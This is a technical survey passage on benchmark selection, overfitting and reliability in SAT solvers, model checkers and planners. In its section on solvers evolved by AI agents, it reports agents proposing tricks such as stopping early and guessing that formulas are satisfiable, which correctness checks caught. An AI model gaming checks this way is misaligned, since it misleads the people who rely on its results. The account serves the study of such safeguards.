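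Li and colleagues refined the idea by looking for communities within communities. Their measures of this hierarchy correlate strongly with running time, and a classifier using them separates easy industrial formulas from hard random or hand-crafted ones with very high accuracy. But an engineer needs to predict which industrial formulas will be hard, which is a more difficult task.

### Hard formulas with good community structure

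Mull and colleagues tested whether community structure is enough to make a formula easy. They first show how to turn any formula into a highly modular one with the same answer. They add a new variable x and, for every two old variables y and z, the clause (x or y or z). Setting x to true satisfies all the new clauses, so the answer doesn't change, but every variable now shares a clause with every other. They then join several copies of this formula into one, giving each copy its own variable names.

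The copies are perfect communities. With c copies, the modularity is at least 1 − 1/c, so 100 copies give at least 0.99. The combined formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is, so a fast method for all highly modular formulas would also solve every SAT formula quickly. The proof also works for several other measures of community structure.

Mull and colleagues' second result concerns a more natural source of formulas than 100 copies of the same one. It is a random model that Jesús Giráldez-Cru and Jordi Levy designed to imitate industrial formulas. The model divides n variables into c equal communities. Each clause falls inside one community with probability p and otherwise connects variables from different communities. The modularity averages at least p − 1/c, so the experimenter can set it high. Mull and colleagues proved that if the number of communities grows more slowly than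 n^(1/10), unsatisfiable formulas from this model almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs. CDCL therefore takes exponential time on them, even though they can be highly modular.

The theorem covers only formulas with very few communities. If we ignore constant factors, a formula with a million variables could have only about four. Each community would then contain a random formula with about 250,000 variables, so it is less surprising that CDCL struggles. Mull and colleagues' experiments suggest that formulas with many more communities are also hard, but the proof doesn't cover them.

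Community structure could still be part of the explanation. Giráldez-Cru and Levy found that, on the model's highly modular formulas, CDCL beats look-ahead solvers, which spend more effort on choosing each split. On the other formulas, it loses to them. CDCL likewise beats look-ahead solvers on industrial formulas and loses to them on random ones. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Geometry on the Proof Complexity of Random Satisfiability* (2020) proves that unsatisfiable formulas are easier to refute in a model where clauses connect only variables that lie near each other in an imagined space. The paper warns that this model is far from a perfect picture of industrial formulas.

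A solver can be slow even when a short proof exists, because it may not find that proof. In *Hard Examples for Common Variable Decision Heuristics* (2020), Marc Vinyals constructed formulas that have resolution proofs of polynomial size but take exponential time for CDCL solvers with several common guessing rules, including some versions of VSIDS. Pigeonhole formulas are hard for a different reason, which is that they have no short resolution proofs. A better rule could handle Vinyals's formulas, but probably no rule handles all formulas of this kind, since Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller have proved that finding a resolution proof close in length to the shortest one is NP-hard.

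### Reordering and renaming

Structural explanations like these don't account for how a formula is written down. Renaming the variables or reordering the clauses leaves the formula's graph and shortest proof the same but can greatly change the running time, as the skeptic test of Brglez and colleagues showed. The 2003 SAT Competition shuffled its formulas, but organizers later stopped because they doubted that shuffling was a good way to measure performance on industrial formulas.

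Biere and Heule wanted a gentler test, so they built a tool that lets users adjust the amount of scrambling. It can move each variable or clause within a limited window, such as 1% of the file, or place it anywhere. It can also swap true and false for some or all variables. Their 118,860 runs had a limit of 5,000 seconds each and used more than 12 years of processor time. For three of the seven solvers, the table gives the number of formulas finished in the original files and the average number across all 20 versions.

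| Solver | 2017 formulas, original | 2017 formulas, average | 2016 application formulas, original | 2016 application formulas, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maplelcm | 208 | 203.9 | 152 | 147.1 |
| cadical | 180 | 175.2 | 154 | 145.8 |
| comspspulsar | 181 | 180.9 | 140 | 137.5 |

The order of lines in a file can change which solver wins when the results are close, but not when one solver is clearly ahead. On the 350 formulas from 2017, maplelcm came first in every version, and most of the other solvers kept roughly the same rank. Results were closer on the 299 application formulas from 2016, where cadical solved the most in the original files but maplelcm solved more on average across versions. Under PAR-2, which also rewards speed, cadical kept its lead on average.

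The experiment also shows how much results vary by chance, since the number of 2017 formulas maplelcm solved had a standard deviation of 4 across the versions. To rule out a win due to a lucky order, Biere and Heule suggest running the old solver on several lightly scrambled versions and checking that the new solver beats it every time. For competitions, they expect careful selection of formulas to matter more than scrambling.

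### How competitions select formulas

The annual SAT Competition has changed how it selects formulas several times. In 2009, the organizers graded application formulas as easy, medium or hard using the past results of three solvers: the two winners of the 2007 industrial category and MiniSat, a widely used older solver. They aimed for 10% easy, 40% medium and 50% hard formulas, with at most 10% of the set from any one source. They noted that the grades were relative, since an "easy" formula could be hard for another kind of solver. The grading did not exclude formulas beyond the reach of existing solvers, and the organizers did not know the answers to 97 of the 292 formulas in the final set.

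Since 2017, teams entering the SAT Competition have had to submit new formulas of their own. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) describes that year's selection. Contributors sent in 1,260 formulas. The organizers removed the 248 that MiniSat solved in under ten minutes, then took at most 14 from each contributor, balancing satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones where possible. To the resulting 300 new formulas they added 100 from earlier competitions. The MiniSat filter works against the bias Hooker described, because it removes formulas that an old solver can solve quickly.

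Under the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* for 2026, each team must submit 20 unseen formulas. At least ten must take MiniSat more than a minute but be solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. The one-hour limit favours formulas that suit the competing solvers. Competition organizers discussed the wider problem at a seminar in October 2025. The seminar report, *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, records the panel's view that benchmarks often come from areas where current tools already do well, and that repeated use of small or unrepresentative sets encourages overfitting.

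A new file can also contain an old formula. The 2026 contest for pseudo-Boolean solvers, which handle linear inequalities over true/false variables, removed duplicates by comparing file checksums. CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* acknowledges that this misses copies with renamed variables or reordered constraints.

The 2026 SAT results give some idea of how hard the unsolved formulas are. The winning sequential solver finished 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. SAtRes reports that Mallob, its own parallel solver, finished 301 on 800 cores within 200 seconds each. Mallob could therefore use up to 160,000 core-seconds per formula, 32 times the sequential limit, and it solved 25 more formulas. The parallel run returned its answers much sooner, but the extra computing power only slightly reduced the number of unsolved formulas.

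### Solvers that AI agents evolved

Language models can now do the tuning that solver developers used to do by hand. In *SolSearch*, Sheng and Huang (2025) had a model repeatedly modify solver code, and they report an 11% improvement in the PAR-2 score of Z3, a widely used solver for richer logical formulas. SATLUTION, the system introduced earlier, evolves whole solvers. According to *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, it started from five solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition and ran for 70 rounds. In each round, one AI agent planned changes and another wrote the code. The new solver had to pass correctness checks, including checks of its proofs, before SATLUTION used 800 computing nodes to measure its speed on the 400 formulas of the 2024 competition.

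To guard against tricks, the researchers banned optimizations for particular formulas and withheld the PAR-2 score for the first 33 rounds so that the agents would not optimize for it. In an early trial without the fixed rules, 7 of 20 rounds failed and another 8 produced much slower solvers. The agents' ideas in such trials included stopping early and predicting that a formula was satisfiable, which the correctness checks caught.

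By about round 50, SATLUTION's solvers had overtaken the 2025 winner on the 2024 formulas. That comparison favours SATLUTION, which had used those formulas as feedback throughout. On the 2025 formulas, which are a better test, SATLUTION's three best solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of 400, while the 2025 winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. The gain therefore carried over, with SATLUTION's best solver 13 formulas ahead of the winner.

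Fewer than half of the 400 formulas used in 2025 were new submissions. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists 184 new submissions, 116 unused submissions from earlier years, and 100 formulas from the competition's Anniversary track, a collection that already existed in 2022. The human developers had the same access to older formulas, so the comparison between solvers may still be fair, but comparing them on only the 184 new formulas would be a stricter test of whether the gains extend to unseen ones.

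A lead of 13 formulas is strong evidence if the researchers picked the three finalists by their 2024 results, but much weaker if they picked them by their 2025 results. If all 70 versions were exactly as good as the 2025 winner, and their scores varied independently with the standard deviation of 4 that maplelcm showed under scrambling, the best of the 70 would still beat the winner by nine or ten formulas through luck alone.

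In 2026, SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* placed AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in their own sub-tracks, with their own awards, and made them ineligible for the regular prizes.

### Evidence that industrial structure persists

Solver developers can answer worries about overfitting by pointing out that their progress carries over to formulas from other years. Biere and colleagues restored 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022 and ran them on the same machines, using formulas from six competitions between 2002 and 2022. Recent solvers clearly beat old ones on all six sets. The result on the 2011 set counters the specific objection that recent organizers choose formulas that suit recent solvers. The researchers acknowledge that they all have a stake in the competition as organizers or participants, but they published their data and code.

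Smaller gains are less certain. The 2022 winner was a modified version of the 2021 winner, and its developers could tune it on the 2021 formulas. In the museum's runs, it did better than its predecessor on those formulas. On the 2022 formulas, which neither team had seen, the 2022 winner solved 281 and the 2021 winner solved 284 (Biere 2024). A difference of three could be due to chance, so these results show only that the newer solver's advantage did not appear on new formulas. Both solved far more than the 2018 winner, which solved 237.

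New uses for solvers can also involve unfamiliar formulas, and newer solvers have had mixed results on these. Biere and colleagues describe a study by Bruno Dutertre that tested solvers on formulas from reasoning about computer arithmetic. Newer solvers improved on MiniSat, but the competition's second-best solver came seventh. Stepan Kochemazov, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva tested competition winners from 2016 to 2020 inside tools for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. These tools call the solver many times on related formulas. The winners did no better than MiniSat, whose first version dates from 2003, except on two families of problems. In a third study, on finding variables that have the same value in every solution, the newer solver CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin.

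The structure that solvers exploit therefore persists beyond one year's benchmark, because engineers keep building systems from parts that interact in limited ways, and their formulas inherit this. It depends on what Malik and Zhang (2009) call the "non-adversarial nature of practical instances", which they say solvers exploit. An engineer who encodes a circuit has no reason to make the formula hard, but someone who wants the solver to time out can start with the pigeonhole formula, which has only 420 variables and 4,221 clauses for 21 pigeons and 20 holes.

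## Model checkers, decision diagrams and stopping rules

A SAT solver checks one formula, but many faults appear only after a system has been running for a while. For example, two programs may work for hours until each waits for the other to finish. A model checker is a verifier that looks for such faults. It takes a description of a system (the model) and searches the states the system can reach for one that breaks the required property. Clarke and Lerda, in *Model Checking*, credit Clarke and Emerson with developing the method in 1981, and Queille and Sifakis with discovering it independently in 1982.

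### State explosion

A state records everything about a system at one moment, such as the value of every bit in its memory. Each added part multiplies the number of possible states, and researchers call this growth "state explosion". Ten machines with ten states each have up to 10¹⁰ combined states, and an eleventh raises the limit to 10¹¹. A circuit with 67 bits of memory can have more than 10²⁰ states. Visiting 10²⁰ states at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years.

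Model checkers can sometimes avoid exploring every state. If ten processes each take one step without affecting each other, they can do so in 3,628,800 different orders, passing through 1,024 different states. When the order makes no difference to the property being checked, a model checker can follow a single order, which has only 11 states. This doesn't help with a synchronous circuit, because all the parts change together at each tick of a clock, so there are no other orders to skip.

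In *Symbolic model checking: 10²⁰ states and beyond*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990) described a way to avoid listing states. Published methods that did list them could handle at most about 10⁸, according to the journal version (1992). The new method stores a set of states as a decision diagram, whose size depends much more on how regular the set is than on how many states it contains.

### Binary decision diagrams

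A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a flowchart for a function of true/false variables. Each node tests one variable and has two exits, one for true and one for false. Every path tests the variables in the same order and ends at 1 or 0, the value of the function. In *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986), Bryant reduces these diagrams by merging identical parts and removing any node whose two exits lead to the same place.

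For a given order of variables, each function has exactly one reduced decision diagram. To check whether two circuits compute the same function, a program can build both diagrams and compare them. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its diagram is a single 0. Building the diagram therefore solves SAT, so we shouldn't expect the diagrams to stay small for every formula.

BDDs do stay small for many useful functions. To determine whether an odd number of n variables is true, a BDD needs to record only whether the count so far is odd or even, which takes 2n + 1 nodes. Parity constraints can force a clause-learning SAT solver into exponentially long proofs, while a BDD for one such constraint on 100 variables has 201 nodes.

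The order in which a decision diagram tests its variables can greatly affect its size. Bryant's example is the function a₁b₁ or a₂b₂ or ... or aₙbₙ, which is true if both members of at least one pair are true. Suppose the diagram tests the variables in the order a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, ..., aₙ, bₙ. If both members of a pair are true, the path ends at 1. Otherwise that pair no longer matters, so the remaining paths meet at the node that tests the next pair. Each pair needs two nodes, and the two end nodes bring the total to 2n + 2.

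If the diagram tests all the a's first, it has to record which ones were true, because each b matters only if its partner was true. The tests of the a's form a full tree with 2ⁿ − 1 nodes. Each of the 2ⁿ patterns of a's leaves a different function of the b's. One of these functions is always 0, and each of the others needs its own node, which adds another 2ⁿ − 1. With the two end nodes, the total is 2ⁿ⁺¹. For ten pairs, this order needs 2,048 nodes, compared with 22 when each a is tested next to its partner. For 30 pairs, it needs about 2.1 billion, compared with 62.

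Bryant notes that finding the best order is intractable, but reports that a person who understands the design can usually choose a good one. The method's success therefore depends partly on the user's knowledge of the circuit.

### The circuits with 10²⁰ states

A BDD can represent a set of states as a function that is true for exactly those states. The set of all 2¹⁰⁰ states of a 100-bit memory is a single node, because the function is always 1. A second diagram, over the present and next values of every bit, describes the steps that the system can take. To look for a reachable bad state, a model checker can then work as follows:

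1. Start with the diagram of the initial states.
2. Combine it with the diagram of steps to find all states one step away, and add them to the set.
3. Repeat until the diagram stops changing.
4. Check whether the final set contains a bad state.

Step 3 takes little computation because equal sets have identical diagrams. Each repetition can add a huge number of states at once, so the number of states in a system is a poor guide to how hard the check was.

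In the journal version, Burch and colleagues tested the method on simple pipelines, circuits that processors use to read two numbers from registers, combine them and write the result back. Each pipeline had four registers and three stages, and could perform addition, exclusive-or (which compares two numbers bit by bit), or both. They checked that each instruction puts the correct result in the right register, allowing for the delay of three clock ticks.

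The registers ranged in width from 1 to 12 bits. The 12-bit pipeline had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. For an 8-bit pipeline with exclusive-or, the diagram of possible steps had 42,000 nodes, and the check took about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time.

The number of nodes grew only in proportion to the width of the registers. Burch and colleagues explain that they grouped together all variables for the same bit position. In an addition, the third bit of the result depends on the third bits of the two numbers and on the carry from the second position. Between one bit position and the next, the diagram therefore needs to record only the carry and a fixed number of control bits. Bryant's interleaved order works for the same reason, since it tests related variables together and the diagram doesn't need to record their values after that.

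The experiment therefore shows that BDDs work well on one regular design at different widths. Burch and colleagues acknowledged that BDDs do not prevent state explosion in all cases, and left open which systems the method suits. They also predicted that with a multiply instruction, the diagrams would "quickly become unmanageable".

### Multiplication

In 1986, Bryant proved that for every order of the inputs, at least one output bit of an n-bit multiplier needs a diagram with at least 2^(n/8) nodes. This lower bound is weak at practical sizes, since it is only 256 nodes for 64-bit numbers. In 1991, Bryant proved that the middle bit of the product needs a diagram whose size grows exponentially with n under every order.

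The diagrams are far larger than the 1986 bound requires. Bryant found that 8-bit multipliers needed at most 5,000 nodes per output, but some outputs needed more than 100,000 once the numbers were longer than 10 bits. The slides *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* give 40,563,945 nodes for all outputs of a 16-bit multiplier, and the count grows 2.86-fold with each further bit. If that rate continued, a 32-bit multiplier would need about 8 × 10¹⁴ nodes, or about 13 petabytes at 16 bytes per node.

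Bryant's example with pairs suggests why no order works for multiplication. In that example, each a has one partner, so an order can put each pair side by side. In a multiplication, every bit of one number is multiplied by every bit of the other, and carries link the results, so an order that puts some partners together separates others.

An engineer who had tested only pipelines that add and compare would have seen linear growth as the registers became wider. Adding one instruction to the design could then make the same model checker run out of memory. The engineer would at least notice this failure and wouldn't mistake it for a proof.

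### Checking a limited number of steps

In *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999), Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti, Edmund Clarke and Yunshan Zhu replaced the diagrams with SAT solving. Their method, bounded model checking, tests whether the system can reach a bad state within k steps. The model checker builds a formula with k + 1 copies of the system's variables, one for each moment. The formula requires the first copy to be an initial state, each later copy to follow from the one before, and at least one copy to be a bad state. A satisfying assignment gives every state in a run that reaches a bad state.

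The formula grows only linearly with k, and nobody has to find a good variable order. A multiplier that would need an enormous BDD can be encoded in a modest number of clauses. The difficulty shifts from building the diagram to solving the formula, which can still take exponential time.

In exchange, the basic method proves nothing beyond k steps. Suppose a counter starts at 0, adds 1 at each tick and triggers a fault at 1,000,000. With k = 100, the solver correctly finds no fault within 100 steps, and it finds none for any k up to 999,999. The check is a full proof only if k is at least the number of steps needed to reach the most distant reachable state, and that number is often unknown or too large to be practical. Later methods restored completeness by adding other reasoning, such as induction, in which the checker proves that no step can lead from a safe state to a bad one.

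Bounded model checking suits systems whose faults appear early. A record of finding many faults quickly is good evidence that the method will find more of the same kind, but that record isn't evidence that systems without a short failure are safe.

### Typical state spaces and surprise models

Researchers can study what model checking problems have in common by treating each one as a graph, with states as dots and possible steps as arrows. Radek Pelánek did this for a large collection of models in *Typical Structural Properties of State Spaces* (2004) and in a longer study in 2008. The graphs differed clearly from random graphs and shared several features. For example, a state usually had only a few possible next states. Pelánek also found differences between application areas, and between academic and industrial models.

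These findings help explain why a model checker can do well on many systems without being fast on every possible graph. They also limit what developers can conclude from their tests. A technique that exploits a feature of communication protocols may not help with a circuit, and a speed-up on small academic examples may not carry over to industrial models.

The Model Checking Contest, an annual competition for tools that analyse systems with many interacting parts, partly tests whether developers have tuned their tools to known models. Entrants can study most of the models in advance, but the organizers also use "surprise" models that entrants see only after submitting their tools. If a tool does much worse on the surprise models than on known models of similar size, tuning to the known models is a likely explanation.

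Surprise models are a stronger test than scrambled SAT formulas because the systems themselves are new. But people who know the field contribute them, often from the same application areas as the known models, so surprise and known models can share structure. Good results on surprise models are therefore better evidence that a tool will work on a new protocol or workflow than on a very different kind of system.

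### A stopping rule that gives the wrong answer

Probabilistic model checkers calculate how likely a system is to reach a certain state, such as a crash. The simplest model is a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. In a Markov decision process (MDP), those probabilities also depend on which action is chosen. Engineers use MDPs to find the highest or lowest probability of failure over all possible choices.

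The usual method is value iteration. It gives the goal the value 1 and every other state 0. In each round, it replaces a state's value with the average of the values of its possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. In an MDP, it does this for each action and keeps the highest or lowest result. After k rounds on a Markov chain, a state's value is the probability of reaching the goal from there within k steps. The values rise towards the right answers but may never reach them, so the program needs a stopping rule. Many programs stop when no value changes by more than a small threshold.

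Suppose a chain has 25 states, numbered 0 to 24. From each of the first 24, the system moves to the next state with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to state 0. From state 24, it goes to the goal or to permanent failure with equal probability. The system will eventually make 24 forward moves in a row and reach state 24, so the probability of reaching the goal from the start is exactly 1/2.

Value iteration with a threshold of one millionth gets this wrong. In round 1, the value of state 24 rises from 0 to 1/2. In round 2, state 23 rises to 1/4, then state 22 to 1/8, and so on, with only one state changing in each round. In round 20, state 5 rises from 0 to 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.00000095. This change is below the threshold, so the program stops. It reports 0 for state 0, whose value would not have changed until round 25.

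Many tools update values in place, so later calculations in the same round can use the new values. If such a tool works backwards from state 24, the first round gives state 0 a value of 2⁻²⁵, about 0.00000003. In the second round, no value changes by more than a millionth, and the tool stops with an answer almost as wrong.

Small changes between rounds can mean that the values are near their limits or that they are rising very slowly. Here, the system takes about 33.5 million steps on average to reach state 24, and value iteration takes about 200 million rounds to raise the start state's value to 0.499. Each extra state in the chain roughly doubles both numbers.

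If an engineer asks for the probability of failure instead of success, the same method again reports 0. The program would then confirm that the system fails less than 1% of the time, when it actually fails half the time. This is worse than blow-up because the engineer gets a definite answer and has no reason to try another tool.

In *Reachability in MDPs* (2014), Haddad and Monmege used the model checker PRISM to demonstrate the problem on a similar chain with two arms. The correct answer was again 1/2. With ten steps in each arm and a threshold of 0.001, PRISM reported 0.000977. When they measured each change relative to the current value, it reported 0.198. Both times, PRISM indicated that the calculation had converged and gave no warning.

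### Bounds from above and below

Haddad and Monmege proposed interval iteration, which adds a second calculation that approaches the answer from above. It starts with 1 for every state except those that can't reach the goal, and these values fall towards the true probabilities. Each true probability always lies between the values from the two calculations, so the program can stop safely when they are close enough. In the 25-state chain, the bounds for the starting state are still 0 and 1 after 20 rounds, so the program would continue. On Haddad and Monmege's own example, interval iteration took 10,548 rounds and placed the answer between 0.4995 and 0.5005.

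The upper calculation can get stuck if an MDP allows the system to circle among a group of states forever. Suppose the system can choose to move back and forth between two states, and the only way out succeeds half the time. Both values start at 1, and each keeps the other at 1, although the highest probability of success is 1/2. Haddad and Monmege avoid this by first merging such groups, called end components.

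Rounding can also make the bounds wrong, because computers usually store only a fixed number of digits. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) presents a version of interval iteration that keeps its guarantee by rounding safely.

In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (2017), Baier, Klein and colleagues tested how much the old stopping rule mattered in practice. Three model checkers that used it, PRISM, MRMC and IscasMC, all failed on a simple example based on Haddad and Monmege's chain. Baier and colleagues then ran PRISM on 294 combinations of models and properties from its benchmark suite, with a threshold of one millionth. The error was larger than the threshold in 67 cases, but it exceeded 0.001 in only two. The largest error was about 0.0013 in an expected value of 3,267.

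In separate work, Baier and colleagues analysed a simplified model of an error handler that had not been designed to cause trouble. They obtained a probability of 0.33 from value iteration and 0.69 from interval iteration. The benchmark had made value iteration look accurate, although the method is unsound, because its models rarely caused the slow convergence that exposes the fault. Someone who relied on the benchmark could reasonably have concluded that the problem had little practical importance.

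In experiments by Baier and colleagues, interval iteration generally added only modestly to the running time. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) offers a faster alternative that runs ordinary value iteration, guesses upper bounds slightly above the results and tries to verify them. If another update raises none of the guessed values, they are valid upper bounds. In the 25-state chain, suppose the program stops after round 20 and adds a millionth to every value. The next update would raise the value of state 4, so the program would reject the guess and continue.

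This method isn't guaranteed to finish, but it finished on every suitable case in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a standard collection. Those results are evidence of its speed. The check on the guess ensures that any answer is correct, so if a new model lacks the structure that makes the method finish, the user has to wait or stop the run but doesn't receive a false probability.

### Rankings that depend on the benchmark

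Policy iteration and linear programming are alternatives to value iteration for analysing an MDP. Policy iteration chooses an action for each state, calculates the resulting probabilities, improves the choices and repeats. Linear programming expresses the whole problem as linear inequalities and uses a general solver to find the best solution. In theory, linear programming seems the best of the three because it takes polynomial time in the worst case, while value iteration and policy iteration can take exponential time.

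*A Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (2023) compared the three approaches and recommended optimistic value iteration as a sensible default, with exceptions. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues repeated the comparison on more varied problems in *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (2026). They ran two independent model checkers, Storm and mcsta, on a new set of 80 instances with a limit of 15 minutes each. The table gives some of the results.

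| Method and tool | Correct | Incorrect | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration, Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Ordinary value iteration, mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Linear programming with Gurobi, Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear programming with HiGHS, mcsta | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| Exact linear programming with SoPlex, Storm | 10 | 0 | 70 |

Nine of the 80 instances have no reference answer, so the "correct" column may include errors that nobody could detect. Even so, the method with the best worst case clearly solved fewer instances. Storm's versions of interval iteration and optimistic value iteration each solved 77 without a known error. Ordinary value iteration was faster, so getting sound answers took some extra time on this set, but it did not reduce the number of instances solved.

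Hartmanns and colleagues selected the MDPs in the new set rather than sampling them at random. They first kept instances that took at least one algorithm more than 5 seconds and that at least one algorithm solved in under 120 seconds. They then chose 80 of the remaining 144 by hand, aiming for variety. Like the filtered benchmarks for constraint solvers, the new set leaves out any instance that was too hard for all the algorithms they tried.

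Some rankings changed with the benchmark. Primal simplex, one of several methods for linear programs in the commercial solver Gurobi, solved the fewest instances of the methods tested in the 2023 study. On the new set, it solved the most, with 50 against 49 for Gurobi's automatic choice. The narrow lead means little by itself, but the move from last place to first shows that choosing a method from one benchmark would be unreliable.

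The older benchmark also did not expose a likely programming error. Its models had only trivial end components, so it barely tested the code for merging them. Hartmanns and colleagues deliberately included models with nontrivial end components in the new set, on which mcsta's interval iteration gave 12 incorrect results and its optimistic value iteration gave two. They attribute these at least partly to bugs in the merging code. Even when an algorithm is proven sound, its implementation can contain mistakes in code that the benchmark never runs.

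Details unrelated to the meaning of a model also affected performance. Storing the states in random order instead of the default order made value iteration two to eight times slower, and policy iteration solved nine fewer instances. The general trends held on different computers, but for more than ten instances, two algorithms commonly differed by 30% on one machine and hardly at all on another.

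Hartmanns and colleagues also built a family of MDPs on which every method they tested that uses ordinary rounded arithmetic fails. It extends Haddad and Monmege's two-armed chain with an action that jumps straight to the end of an arm. Jumping initially looks best, but it succeeds with probability 1/2, while moving along the arms step by step succeeds with probability 2/3. For arms of moderate length, the programs wrongly report about 1/2. Gurobi fails beyond length 18 at its default precision and beyond 28 at its strictest setting. Storm's exact arithmetic gives the right answer but takes longer.

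Hartmanns and colleagues also tested methods on 200 MDPs from an application, a system that uses uncertain observations of a running machine to estimate the risk of letting it continue. These MDPs contain many transitions back to the initial state, like the chains on which the simple stopping rule fails. Ordinary value iteration gave wrong answers on many of them, and methods based on value iteration did clearly worse than policy iteration and linear programming. The default method that did best on the general benchmark would therefore be a poor choice for such a monitor.

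## Planners on competition problems and on random problems

A model checker searches the states a system can reach for a bad one, while a planner searches the same kind of space for a plan, a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. If an engineer names a bad state as the goal, such as two trains on the same stretch of track, any plan the planner finds is a way for the system to fail. Researchers have compared planners on both competition problems and random ones, with very different results.

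### A graph too large to write down

In classical planning, the planner is given the starting state and an exact description of what each action does. A state assigns a value, usually true or false, to each variable. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which change some of the variables. As in model checking, the states and the steps between them form a graph, and a plan is a path through it from the start to the goal. Twenty true/false variables give about a million states, and 60 give about 10¹⁸, so a planner works from the list of actions and generates states only as it needs them.

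Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, harder problems too. A satisfying assignment is a short proof that a SAT formula is satisfiable, but even the shortest plan for a planning problem can be very long. The shortest solution to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 30 discs takes 2³⁰ − 1 moves, more than a billion.

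### Ignoring what actions undo

*The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) describes FF, a planner that outperformed every other fully automatic entrant at the 2000 planning competition. Planning competitions group problems into domains. Problems in a domain share the same kinds of action, such as loading, driving and unloading, but differ in details such as the number of trucks and parcels.

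FF estimates how far a state is from the goal by solving an easier version of the problem in which actions never make anything false. Suppose a van and parcel A are in Leeds, parcel B is in York, and the parcels have to swap places. The shortest plan has six actions: load A, drive to York, unload A, load B, drive to Leeds, unload B. In the easier version, "the van is in Leeds" stays true after the van drives to York, so the van is in both cities and can unload B in Leeds without driving back. This "relaxed" plan has five actions, so the estimate for the starting state is 5.

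As the van carries out the real plan, the estimate goes from 5 to 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. It stays at 4 when the van first drives to York, because the van now has to return to Leeds for B. To get past steps that don't lower the estimate, FF looks one step ahead, then two, and so on, until it finds a state with a lower estimate. It moves there and repeats the process without reconsidering earlier moves. In this example, it never has to look more than two steps ahead.

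Finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, so FF uses one it can find in polynomial time. It also saves work by trying only the actions that the relaxed plan suggests are useful first steps. If the search gets stuck, FF starts again with a slower method that considers every action.

Hoffmann and Nebel chose FF's search strategy and shortcuts by watching how it behaved on problems from eight common domains, and they acknowledged that this biased FF towards those problems. They also observed that almost none of the existing benchmarks was particularly hard. In nearly every domain, a program written for that domain could in principle find a plan in polynomial time, though not always the shortest one.

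### Why the estimate works on competition problems

FF's search has difficulty at a local minimum, where every route to a lower estimate first passes through a higher one. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2005) examines how often this happens in 30 domains, including all those from the first four international competitions. It assumes an ideal version of FF that always finds the shortest relaxed plan, and considers only solvable problems.

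Hoffmann proved that local minima never occur in 13 of the 30 domains. In four more, a fixed number of steps is always enough to escape a local minimum, however large the problem. In 12 of these 17 domains, the search also never has to look further than a fixed number of steps to get past a flat stretch. The number of states within a fixed number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so the ideal FF solves every solvable problem in those 12 domains in polynomial time.

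The real FF excelled in 11 of the 12 domains. The exception was the dining philosophers domain, where the proven limit is 31 steps. Hoffmann also sampled states from random problems and found that FF's approximate estimate mostly kept the good qualities of the ideal one.

Stacking blocks shows how the estimate can mislead. Suppose a robot arm holds block C, block B stands on block A, and the goal is to have B on the table with C on top of it. The arm has to put C down before it can move B. In the relaxed version, the arm can place C on B first and still lift B, because "the top of B is free" stays true. This relaxed plan has three actions, so the estimate is 3. Putting C down, the correct first move, raises it to 4.

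With taller stacks, the local minima can be arbitrarily deep. To move a tower of blocks onto another block, the arm has to take the whole tower apart, and the estimate rises as it does so. But if the domain's author leaves out the arm and lets blocks move directly, there are no local minima. FF is much faster on this version, although leaving out the arm also halves the length of the plans.

The choice of problems within a domain matters too. Hoffmann proved that local minima can be arbitrarily hard to escape in the Airport, Assembly and Rovers domains, yet FF did quite well on the competition problems from all three. Those problems included few of the difficult cases that the domains allow. The Airport problems, for example, had few situations in which planes block each other, so someone who saw only the results could have overestimated how well FF handles airport traffic.

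### Rintanen's random problems

In *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning*, Rintanen (2004) tested planners on randomly generated problems, which were not designed to resemble an application. Each action has three preconditions and sets two variables. The goal is the single state in which every variable has the opposite of its starting value. As the number of actions increases, the problems go from almost never having a plan to almost always having one. The hardest problems lie near this transition, as with random SAT formulas.

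Bylander had earlier studied such problems with a sampling method that Rintanen calls Model B, which draws every action independently. Rintanen noticed that this method can produce problems that are trivially unsolvable because there is a variable that no action sets to its goal value. With 20 variables and 40 actions, a given variable has about a 13% chance of this fault. If we treat the variables as independent, only about 6% of the problems avoid it for all 20 variables. With 60 variables and 120 actions, only about one in 5,000 does.

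Rintanen therefore introduced two new models. Model C requires that, for each variable, at least one action makes it true and at least one makes it false. In Model A, the actions also set every variable to true and to false about equally often. This rules out some other trivial failures, such as when two variables must each be true before any action can make the other true.

The study compared three planners, each with a limit of ten minutes per problem:

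- FF works as described above.
- LPG starts with a flawed plan and repairs it by local search.
- SP, which Rintanen had helped to develop, translates planning into SAT. Like bounded model checking, it asks whether a plan of a given length exists and increases the length until the answer is yes. Its SAT solver uses clause learning.

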